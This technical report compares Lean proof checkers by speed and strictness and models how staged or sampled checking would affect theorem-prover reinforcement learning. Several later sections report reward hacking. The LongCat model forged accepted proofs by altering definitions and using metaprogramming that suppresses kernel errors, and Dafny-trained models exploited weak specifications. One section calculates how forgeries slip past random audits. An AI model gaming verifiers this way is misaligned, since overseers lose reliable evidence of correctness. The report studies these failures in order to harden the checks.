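| Isolating the candidate | No | Candidates in a shared process can affect one another |

Loading Mathlib often takes up the largest share of the time needed to check a short proof. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, call it the main bottleneck in their verifier. Keeping Mathlib loaded saved them about 10 seconds per verification on average. Import time depends heavily on whether the operating system still has the files in memory. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) reports 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for a warm import and about 29 seconds for a cold one from disk. Recompiling one of that project's heavy proof files took 6 to 14 seconds, so a cold import can take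 longer than checking the proof.

One way to share the import is to put several candidates in the same file. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) gives times for checking 100,000 formal statements, without proofs, on a machine with 8 processors. Separate checks took 6.2 seconds per statement on average, and checks in groups of 20 took 0.8 seconds. If F is the fixed cost of a run and s the cost of each statement, then:

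> F + s = 6.2
>
> F/20 + s = 0.8

This gives about 5.7 seconds for F and 0.5 for s, so roughly nine tenths of the time for a separate check was spent on work unrelated to the statement. The calculation ignores groups that failed and had to be rechecked one statement at a time. For example, unmatched parentheses in one statement could make a whole group time out, so a quick text check removed statements with this error first.

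*VERITAS* (2026) describes the same method for proofs. Its search puts several candidates into one file as separate theorems, runs Lean once and identifies the failed candidates from the positions of the error messages. This is a sensible way to save time when a search needs quick feedback, but it is unsafe as the source of a reward because a candidate that changes the meaning of `+` or tampers with the environment can affect every theorem after it.

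A strict verifier also can't reuse work that the solver has already done. In the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model works on its proof in one container, and Comparator compiles the submission again in another with a clean copy of Lean. The extra compilation is manageable for one final submission, but in training the verifier would repeat it for every rollout.

Memory can also limit how many checks run at once. In *count-catcher* (2026), a Lean tool that checks certificates for counting problems, Mathlib uses most of the memory. Lean maps compiled files into memory, so processes on one machine can normally share a single copy, but separate virtual machines generally cannot. Stronger isolation may therefore need more memory as well as more time.

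### Kimina, AXLE and a fresh Lean process

Kimina Lean Server keeps a pool of Lean REPL processes that have already loaded their imports. When a proof arrives, the server sends it to a process with the right imports, and the process elaborates only the remaining text. If the server needs room for other imports, it discards the least recently used set. Reusing each process for many proofs makes the server fast, but it also means one candidate could interfere with the next.

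AXLE also keeps Mathlib loaded but isolates each request. In June 2026 Xin and colleagues compared the two with the simplest method, which starts a new Lean process for each proof. They used 5,000 competition proofs on Lean 4.27.0 and ran eight at a time on a machine with eight processors. They tested only compilation, not statement comparison or replay.

| System | Median latency | 90% finished within | Throughput | Mean latency (calculated) |
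|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 per second | 3.8 s |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 per second | 3.8 s |
| Fresh Lean process | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 per second | 7.8 s |

All three systems gave the same verdict on every proof, with 4,708 passing, 287 failing and 5 timing out at the 150-second limit. Keeping Mathlib loaded doubled throughput without changing any verdicts.

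Isolation slowed checking only slightly. AXLE's median time was 0.3 seconds higher than Kimina's, but its throughput was only 2% lower, because a minority of slow proofs took up most of the processor time. On this evidence, speed is a weak reason to run untrusted candidates in a shared process. However, AXLE has no separate judge, so these figures don't measure how much Comparator's design slows checking.

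Xin and colleagues built AXLE, but their comparison with Kimina seems fair. They turned off some record-keeping that AXLE normally does and Kimina does not, and they left out network delays. The proofs came from a dataset of mostly short, valid proofs, so a model early in training could produce proofs that take much longer to check.

They also varied the number of requests that AXLE handled at once on the same machine.

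| Requests at once | Median latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 s | 0.29 per second |
| 2 | 0.97 s | 0.57 per second |
| 4 | 0.98 s | 1.11 per second |
| 8 | 1.05 s | 2.09 per second |
| 16 | 4.68 s | 2.09 per second |

Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests until there was one for each processor. Beyond that, additional requests only slowed one another down. The verdicts stayed the same because the 150-second limit was long enough for the slower checks to finish, but with a much shorter limit an overloaded machine would start rejecting valid proofs.

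### verify_proof, SafeVerify and Comparator

Xin and colleagues' comparison of three strict checkers on 1,000 real requests also provides the best available figures for time and throughput. Each checker ran on a machine with 16 processors, handled four requests at a time and had up to 600 seconds per request.

| Tool | Median latency | Throughput | "Total wall" | Requests without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
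| verify_proof | 0.97 s | 0.43 per second | 9,205 s | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 per second | 37,258 s | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 per second | 151,267 s | 62 |

The "Total wall" column makes sense only as the sum of the times for all the requests. The term would normally mean the time from the start of the test to the end, as it does in the compilation test, but all three rows are too high for that by a factor of about four, which is the number of requests running at once. For example, at 0.43 requests per second, verify_proof would finish 1,000 requests in about 2,300 seconds, a quarter of the figure in the table.

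Dividing the total times by 1,000 gives means of about 9 seconds for verify_proof, 37 for SafeVerify and 151 for Comparator. Comparator takes 99 times as long as verify_proof at the median but about 16 times as long on average. The mean is the better guide to how many machines a training run needs, because slow requests occupy processors too. The 62 requests that Comparator abandoned at 600 seconds account for about a quarter of its total time. They would have taken longer to finish, so its true mean is somewhat higher.

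The two ratios differ because some candidates are slow for every tool. On a typical short proof, verify_proof finishes in a second, and almost all of Comparator's time is additional work. The same additional work affects the ratio less when a proof takes minutes to elaborate.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the defences in the slower tools, which reload the imports for every request and replay the proof. They don't time these steps separately, and their results suggest that replay is only part of the explanation. Comparator took 95.7 seconds or longer on at least 500 requests. Only 120 requests in the whole test were accepted or timed out, so at least 380 of the slow ones were rejected. verify_proof rejected those candidates without any replay, so they had faults such as a missing proof or the wrong statement. According to its documentation, Comparator checks for these faults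 before replay. If it stops at the first fault, it spent most of its time on those requests building and exporting files.

Training systems could easily share some of Comparator's work across rollouts. Suppose a batch contains eight rollouts for each of 128 theorems. Running Comparator separately on each rollout means preparing a reference 1,024 times, although there are only 128 different references. A training system could export each reference once on a trusted machine and reuse the text, which would preserve Comparator's rule that no candidate runs before the reference is ready. Nobody seems to have published how much time this saves.

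The test has other limits as a guide to how long checks would take during training. The team that ran it built the fastest of the three tools, and only that tool had Mathlib loaded in advance. The comparison therefore shows how long the programs take as published, but their checks may need much less time. Each request had four processors and 32 GiB of memory available on average, so the results do not show how many copies of Comparator could run on the machine before they slowed one another down.

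### leanchecker and nanoda on one candidate

There seem to be no published timings for leanchecker or nanoda on a single training candidate. The available evidence comes from larger projects or from tools that combine several steps.

SafeVerify replays the compiled reference and candidate, so its running time gives a rough idea of how long replay takes with trusted imports. In the AXLE test, compiling a short proof in a fresh Lean process took a median of 5.14 seconds. Two such compilations would take 10.3 seconds, slightly more than SafeVerify's median total of 10.1 seconds. The proofs and machines were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that replaying a short candidate's own declarations takes little time compared with starting Lean and loading Mathlib.

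If so, leanchecker in its default mode should add a few seconds to a typical short candidate, mostly to reload Mathlib. A server could avoid much of this delay by keeping a trusted replay process running with Mathlib loaded. Sharing this process between candidates is less dangerous than sharing one during compilation, provided it receives each candidate as exported text and not as an .olean file.

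A fresh replay reuses no earlier checking and takes far longer. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a mathematical text with a companion proof library in Lean, reports that all 142 parts of the library passed leanchecker with `--fresh` on a computing cluster, but it gives no times. If every part imported all of Mathlib and each replay took the roughly 45 minutes that Carneiro measured for Mathlib, the check would need over 100 hours of processor time. That might be acceptable once for a published result, but it is impractical for every rollout.

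The closest measurement for nanoda comes from Akiyama (2026), *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*. Language models wrote most of the proof, which shows that a certain highly regular network with 266 points cannot exist.

| | Lean build | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 884 s | 24.5 s |
| Peak memory of the largest process | 3.85 GiB | 1.81 GiB |
| What it covered | 258 project modules, with Mathlib already compiled | 77,402 declarations, including those from Mathlib |

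nanoda needed less than 3% of the time that Lean took to build the project. This looks cheap, but the figure leaves out the time to export the proof, and the ratio would be quite different for a short candidate. Since nanoda also rechecks the library declarations in an export, its running time depends more on how much of Mathlib the theorem uses than on the length of the model's proof. `add_swap` depends on very little and should take a tiny fraction of a second. A two-line proof about real numbers could depend on tens of thousands of declarations and take several seconds, even if Lean elaborated those two lines almost at once.

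### Verification time in a training step

Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, measured how long verification takes during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on eight GPUs. In each step, the prover wrote eight proofs for each of 128 problems, and 64 Lean workers checked the 1,024 proofs with a limit of 60 seconds per proof.

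Checking a batch took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the 1,050-second step. The GPUs were idle during the check. The workers already kept their imports loaded, and the check was ordinary compilation without replay or a separate judge.

The software was not unusually slow. On 10,000 other proofs, with 64 workers on a machine with 72 processors, Kimina took 0.164 seconds per proof and the EPFL system took 0.179, or 9% longer. These figures must be averages over the whole batch, since 64 workers were running at once. The EPFL system also confirmed that each proof kept the original statement and contained no forbidden constructs such as `sorry`, so a basic comparison of statements probably adds no more than 9% to the checking time.

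Changing the workload made a much bigger difference. When Milikic and colleagues checked proofs from three public provers on a different machine, with 64 workers and a limit of 180 seconds per command, each proof took 1.20 seconds on average, almost seven times as long. Throughput on one collection of proofs is therefore a poor predictor of throughput on another.

Going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, but going from 64 to 96 raised it by less than 1%. Milikic and colleagues suggest that the slowest checks determine how long a batch takes. Slow checks can explain only part of the 420 seconds, because the time limit prevents one proof from delaying a batch by much more than a minute. The workers may also have been competing for the same processors, as AXLE's did when it handled 16 requests on 8 processors.

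Shortening the time limit easily speeds up a step, but it causes false rejections. With the 60-second limit, 870 of 24,576 rollouts in one sample timed out. Milikic and colleagues gave these proofs up to 600 seconds and got a verdict on 797, of which 463 were valid. About 3% of the valid proofs in the sample had earned no reward because they were slow to check.

They then trained the same model with a limit of 13 seconds. Each step took 720 seconds instead of 1,050, but the results were worse.

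| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |

The MiniF2F scores come from one training run per limit, so the exact differences may not recur in other runs. Their direction makes sense, since a short limit discourages any method that produces slow proofs, including valid ones.

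Milikic and colleagues also tried using neural networks, run on the GPUs, to predict Lean's verdict. They stopped each round of checking after about 90 seconds and used predictions for the 57% of proofs that Lean had not finished. The model reached 62.2% with one attempt, about the same as with full checks. But the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% early in training to 28.9% later, which looks like drift. That is a serious loss of reliability for the time saved, because a prediction gives none of the guarantees of a kernel check.

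The AXLE and EPFL figures together give a rough estimate of how much time stricter checking would add to such a run. On average, SafeVerify took 28 seconds longer per request than verify_proof, and Comparator took 142 seconds longer. With 1,024 candidates and 64 workers, each worker checks 16 candidates per step.

| Verification of every rollout | Extra time per step | Estimated step time |
|---|---|---|
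| Lean alone, 60-second limit | None | 1,050 s |
| With SafeVerify | About 450 s | About 1,500 s |
| With Comparator | About 2,270 s | About 3,320 s |

Adding SafeVerify would make training take over 40% longer, and adding Comparator would make it take about three times as long. These estimates assume that the extra time would be the same on EPFL's proofs and machines, that 64 copies could run without slowing one another down, and that the preparation of references isn't shared. Sharing it would reduce the extra time.

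Large developers can use more processors. According to Milikic and colleagues, Kimina-Prover Preview's developers reported using 640 for verification during reinforcement learning in 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from 2024, used thousands to run Lean during its proof search. More processors let more checks run at the same time, but they do not make a single check much faster. In the EPFL run, generating proofs and updating the model took about 630 seconds per step. A single candidate that ran in Comparator up to the 600-second limit could therefore nearly double that time, even if every other candidate finished within seconds.

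## Choosing which checks run during training

A developer who finds Comparator too slow to run on every rollout can still run it on some of them during training. Full checking runs the strict check on every candidate. Staged checking runs a fast check first and sends only the candidates that pass to the strict check. Sampled checking rewards every candidate that passes the fast check and runs the strict check on a random share of those proofs, or only at the final evaluation.

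In the examples below, the light check is Axiom Math's verify_proof and the strict check is Comparator, which adds replay and a separate judge. A forged proof is an invalid proof that passes the light check.

### A cheap check before the strict one

Under staged checking, a candidate earns a reward only if it passes both the cheap check and Comparator. Every rewarded proof would therefore have earned the same reward under full checking. Staging adds no false acceptances even if the cheap check accepts everything, although running the cheap check would then waste time.

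This argument assumes that the low-compute stage, which runs the candidate's code, cannot change the files that Comparator uses. That stage therefore needs its own sandbox, and Comparator should run on a clean machine and receive only the candidate's source text. *FrontierMath Erdős* separates the model's workspace from Comparator in this way, and neither container has a network connection.

Staging can still lose valid proofs, because a proof that the first check wrongly rejects never reaches Comparator. With SafeVerify as the first stage, Xin and colleagues would have lost seven of the 58 valid proofs in their test. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, had a similar problem. It accepted only proofs that passed SafeVerify, but Comparator verified two more when it rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions. SafeVerify had rejected those two only because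 it ran out of resources. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

A developer can estimate this loss by also sending a few rejected candidates to Comparator. In a batch of 4,096 with about 3,840 rejections, checking 1% of the rejected candidates would take one worker about an hour and a half.

The guarantee is also limited to rewards for complete proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a reward that also gives credit for individual tactics. Once Lean reports an error at one tactic, that tactic and all later ones count as failures. Comparator checks finished proofs, so any credit for the earlier tactics in a failed proof would depend only on the low-compute stage.

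### Worker-hours for a batch of 4,096

Let N be the number of candidates, c the mean time for the cheap check, C the mean time for the strict check and p the share of candidates that pass the cheap check. The total times are:

> full checking = N × C
>
> staged checking = N × (c + p × C)

In the test by Xin and colleagues, c was 9.2 seconds and C was 151.3 seconds. Of the 938 requests on which Comparator reached a verdict, verify_proof accepted 58, so p is about 6.2%. A batch of 4,096 candidates might be eight attempts at each of 512 theorems.

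| Schedule | Candidates sent to Comparator | Worker-hours | Time with 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 0 | 10.5 | 10 minutes |
| Staged checking | 253 | 21 | 20 minutes |
| Full checking | 4,096 | 172 | 2 hours 41 minutes |

Staged checking takes twice as long as the fast check alone, and full checking takes 16 times as long. Using SafeVerify instead of Comparator as the second stage would reduce the staged total to about 13 hours but bring back SafeVerify's false rejections and its reliance on .olean files.

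These figures assume that Comparator takes the average time on accepted proofs. Accepted proofs could take longer, because Comparator replays only proofs that pass the other checks. They could also take less time, because the average includes 62 requests that timed out, and verify_proof had rejected at least 61 of them. Even if every accepted proof took the full 600 seconds allowed, staged checking would need about 53 worker-hours, less than a third of the time for full checking.

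The advantage shrinks as the model improves and more of its proofs pass.

| Share passing the cheap check | Staged checking | Full checking |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 21 hours | 172 hours |
| 20% | 45 hours | 172 hours |
| 50% | 97 hours | 172 hours |
| 80% | 148 hours | 172 hours |
| 94% | 172 hours | 172 hours |

Above 94%, the fast check takes more time than it saves. Few training runs are likely to stay there for long, because developers usually stop training on theorems that the model always proves. The table also uses a constant time per proof, although a better model may write longer proofs that take longer to check.

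The developer can also save time if the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. A group in which all eight attempts pass then has no effect on the model, so Comparator can skip it without any risk that the update will reinforce a forged proof. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of passing, about 43% of groups would pass completely, and skipping them would reduce staged checking from 165 worker-hours to 91. This works only for the reward, so any accepted proofs that the developer also stores as training examples still need the strict check.

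### Auditing a sample of accepted proofs

Checking a sample of the accepted proofs takes much less worker time than checking all of them. Auditing 5% of the 253 accepted proofs means running Comparator on about 13 of them, which adds half a worker-hour to the batch.

If a share f of accepted proofs are forged and the developer audits a share q, the chance of finding at least one forgery among n accepted proofs is:

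> 1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ

This assumes that Comparator catches every forgery it checks. With f = 0.1% and q = 5%, each accepted proof has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a forgery that Comparator catches. The chance of catching at least one is 39% after 10,000 accepted proofs (about 40 batches of 253) and 95% after 60,000 (about 237 batches). By then, the model will have produced about 60 forgeries and been rewarded for about 57 of them.

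The share of forgeries is unlikely to stay at 0.1%, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. If 5% of proofs are audited, a forged proof earns 0.95 on average, while an honest failure earns 0. Reducing the average reward for forgery to zero would require a penalty for each detected forgery of 19 times the reward for a valid proof. A single false rejection would then cancel the reward for 19 valid proofs. Random audits are therefore useful for detecting problems but do little to discourage forgery.

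*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a gap in its reward. During reinforcement learning, the 560-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the training problems suddenly rose at around step 80. The model had learned to exploit a reward that required a proof to compile and to keep the definition of the target theorem, but let the model change everything around the theorem.

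The team then wrote a stricter check that parses the source and looks for forbidden changes. They repaired the reward and restarted training from step 80. Afterwards they compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compilation and target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
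| All of these and the stricter source check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

With the original reward, 71% of the proofs that earned a reward at step 100 failed the stricter check. A 5% audit would have examined about 50 of the 999 accepted proofs and found about 36 bad ones, which would have made the problem obvious. But the model had already learned the behavior by then. It also produced far fewer acceptable proofs than the repaired model, which suggests that forged proofs had displaced valid ones.

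The size of that difference is uncertain, because the repaired model trained against the same check that later scored it. The check also works on source text, so it can reject a legitimate use of a forbidden feature. This may partly explain why 203 of the repaired model's 702 otherwise accepted proofs failed the check. Another possible reason is that some of the bad behavior was already present at step 80.

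Forged proofs can also affect training after the update that rewarded them. Kripner and Straka store their prover's successful proofs and train on them again later. They also give the prover fewer attempts at a theorem once it has found a single-tactic proof, because no shorter proof exists. If such a proof were forged, the prover would keep learning from it and have fewer chances to find a valid one. Besides fixing the checker, a developer who discovers a forgery may therefore need to go back to an earlier version of the model, recheck the stored proofs and return theorems wrongly counted as solved to the training set.

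Vamshi and Yang recommend auditing models whose number of solved problems rises unusually fast. The LongCat team noticed their problem this way, but one that inflates the count less could go unnoticed. With 32 samples per problem, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve 13 PutnamBench problems, but four of the solutions were invalid. The Goedel model validly solved 18 with the same number of samples, so a score of 13 would hardly have looked suspicious.

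Waiting until the final evaluation protects the published score, but it cannot undo what the model learned from forged proofs.

### Slow proofs and missing rewards

A strict check can also distort training by taking too long. Suppose that four of eight attempts pass, three are wrong and one is a valid proof that times out. If a pass earns 1 and a timeout counts as 0, the average reward is 1/2, and the slow proof's reward relative to that average is −1/2, the same as for the wrong attempts. If the slow proof is the only valid attempt, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

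Long proofs are more likely to time out, so the time limit acts as an unintended penalty on length. Kripner and Straka deliberately reward short proofs by lowering the reward as the proof tree gets deeper. Under their rule, a long proof still receives more reward than a failed one, whereas a proof that times out is treated the same as a failure.

Leaving timeouts out of the group's average creates another incentive, although it seems fairer, because the model could avoid a penalty by making wrong proofs too slow to check. In the example above, four of the seven remaining attempts pass, so each wrong proof gets −4/7, while the proof that timed out gets no penalty.

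Retrying with a longer time limit is safer, and it need not delay the whole batch if the training system can use late results. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* already trains on rollouts from earlier versions of the model and limits how much outdated ones can change the weights. A rollout whose Comparator verdict arrives late could be handled the same way, although it would be less useful by then.

Staging also reduces timeouts, since almost all the requests that timed out in Comparator had failed verify_proof. That may change as a model learns to write longer valid proofs.

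### Whether the reward needs the strictest check

Ammanamanchi and colleagues want "maximally strict verification in RL reward signals" because they expect trained provers to find any loophole that increases their reward. Xin and colleagues agree that a model trained with a lax verifier would learn to game its reward. But Xin and colleagues chose not to defend against environment manipulation, because a training step can send thousands of proofs at once and replay would slow down every check.

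Among 1,000 production requests, they found no invalid proof that passed verify_proof but failed Comparator or SafeVerify. The seven accepted proofs that SafeVerify rejected were all valid. This supports their choice for the customers they have in mind, who want to know whether their own proofs are correct. It is much weaker evidence about rare forgeries, because only 58 of the proofs passed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of accepted proofs are forged, they would need about 3,000 accepted proofs with no forgeries. Running Comparator on that many would take about 126 worker-hours, which seems manageable for a service that has handled over 500 million requests.

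Even that test would describe only current production traffic, whereas in training the verdicts change the model that writes the next proofs. Suppose a model produces a working forgery once in a million candidates. A sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but a training run with batches of 4,096 would reward one about every 244 batches. Production traffic may indicate how often forgeries occur before training starts to favor them, but not how often they will occur afterwards.

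People in the Lean community expected this difference. Hatfield (2026) started a Zulip discussion, *zero-trust AI benchmark*, in February, the month before the LongCat paper came out. In that discussion, Adomas Baliuka said he knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on benchmarks, but he thought they might in time, especially if developers trained them on direct feedback from the proof assistant.

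The LongCat case supports Ammanamanchi and colleagues only in part. Most of the nine kinds of cheating the LongCat team identified involved changed statements or definitions, added assumptions or unsafe declarations. verify_proof has rules against all of these, so the case mainly supports including statement comparison and an axiom audit in the reward. But the team also lists metaprogramming that bypasses normal elaboration or suppresses kernel errors. The LongCat model learned this kind of cheating from a pass/fail reward alone, and only a check that does not trust the candidate's environment can reliably stop it.

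Provers do not necessarily find every loophole. Vamshi and Yang found no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` among the successes of the Goedel and Kimina models, although both models had gone through reinforcement learning and used the same server as DeepSeek's. Their training may have closed that loophole, or they may never have come across it, since a model can learn only from forgeries it happens to produce.

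Even the strictest proof checker cannot repair a weak specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification of what it should do. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of them exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problem. After Tan removed weak tasks and let the model revise its work in response to the verifier, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so comparing them does not show how much cheating occurred. The verifier worked correctly in both cases, and a stricter one would have made no difference.

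The case for including a strict check in the reward is stronger for the narrower problem of environment manipulation. Xin and colleagues themselves advise adding a strict checker for adversarial or external code. The model has been trained to get its proofs accepted, so treating its output as external code seems right, even if the developer who sends the proofs to verify_proof is honest. Staged checking keeps the extra compute low while few proofs pass. The check also matters most at this stage, because a lone forgery on a hard theorem gets almost all the credit in its group.

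### What published systems run

Systems described in 2025 and 2026 tend to use stricter checks at the end than during training or search.

| System | During training or search | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean's pass/fail result | Lean 4.9.0, probably through the REPL |
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Compilation and target theorem at first, then also the stricter source check | Compilation and a strict comparison with the original theorem |
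| Kripner and Straka's prover | The Lean REPL, with a check of each new part of the proof | Compilation of the whole proof as separate Lean code |
| Vamshi and Yang's search | Compilation and a scan for `sorry` | Axiom audit of every compiled proof |
| *OEIS Open* | No training | SafeVerify, with Comparator as a cross-check |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | No training | Comparator in a separate container |

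The two benchmarks that use Comparator check only finished submissions, so each check can take several minutes. The training systems rely on compilation and additional checks that their developers mostly wrote themselves. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* also bases its reward for complete proofs on Lean's ordinary check.

Some of this may be because developers don't know about the stricter tools. Hatfield called his benchmark "zero-trust" and checked proofs by compiling them, banning 19 words and auditing axioms. He first heard of Comparator when Johan Commelin recommended it, and then decided to add it to the next version. The benchmark's only accepted proof had a different fault, because it proved a simple result already in the literature that the problem collection had wrongly labelled as open.

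*LongCat-Flash-Prover* has a related weakness. One language model translates its training problems into Lean, and two others vote on whether each translation is faithful. If they accept a mistranslation, a proof of the wrong statement can earn a full reward, however strict the proof checker is.

The LongCat model can also call the Lean compiler while writing a proof, so one rollout may require several checks before the final verdict. Running Comparator on every call would be far too slow. A faster check is enough for this feedback, provided that it runs in its own sandbox and the reward still depends on Comparator's check of the finished proof.
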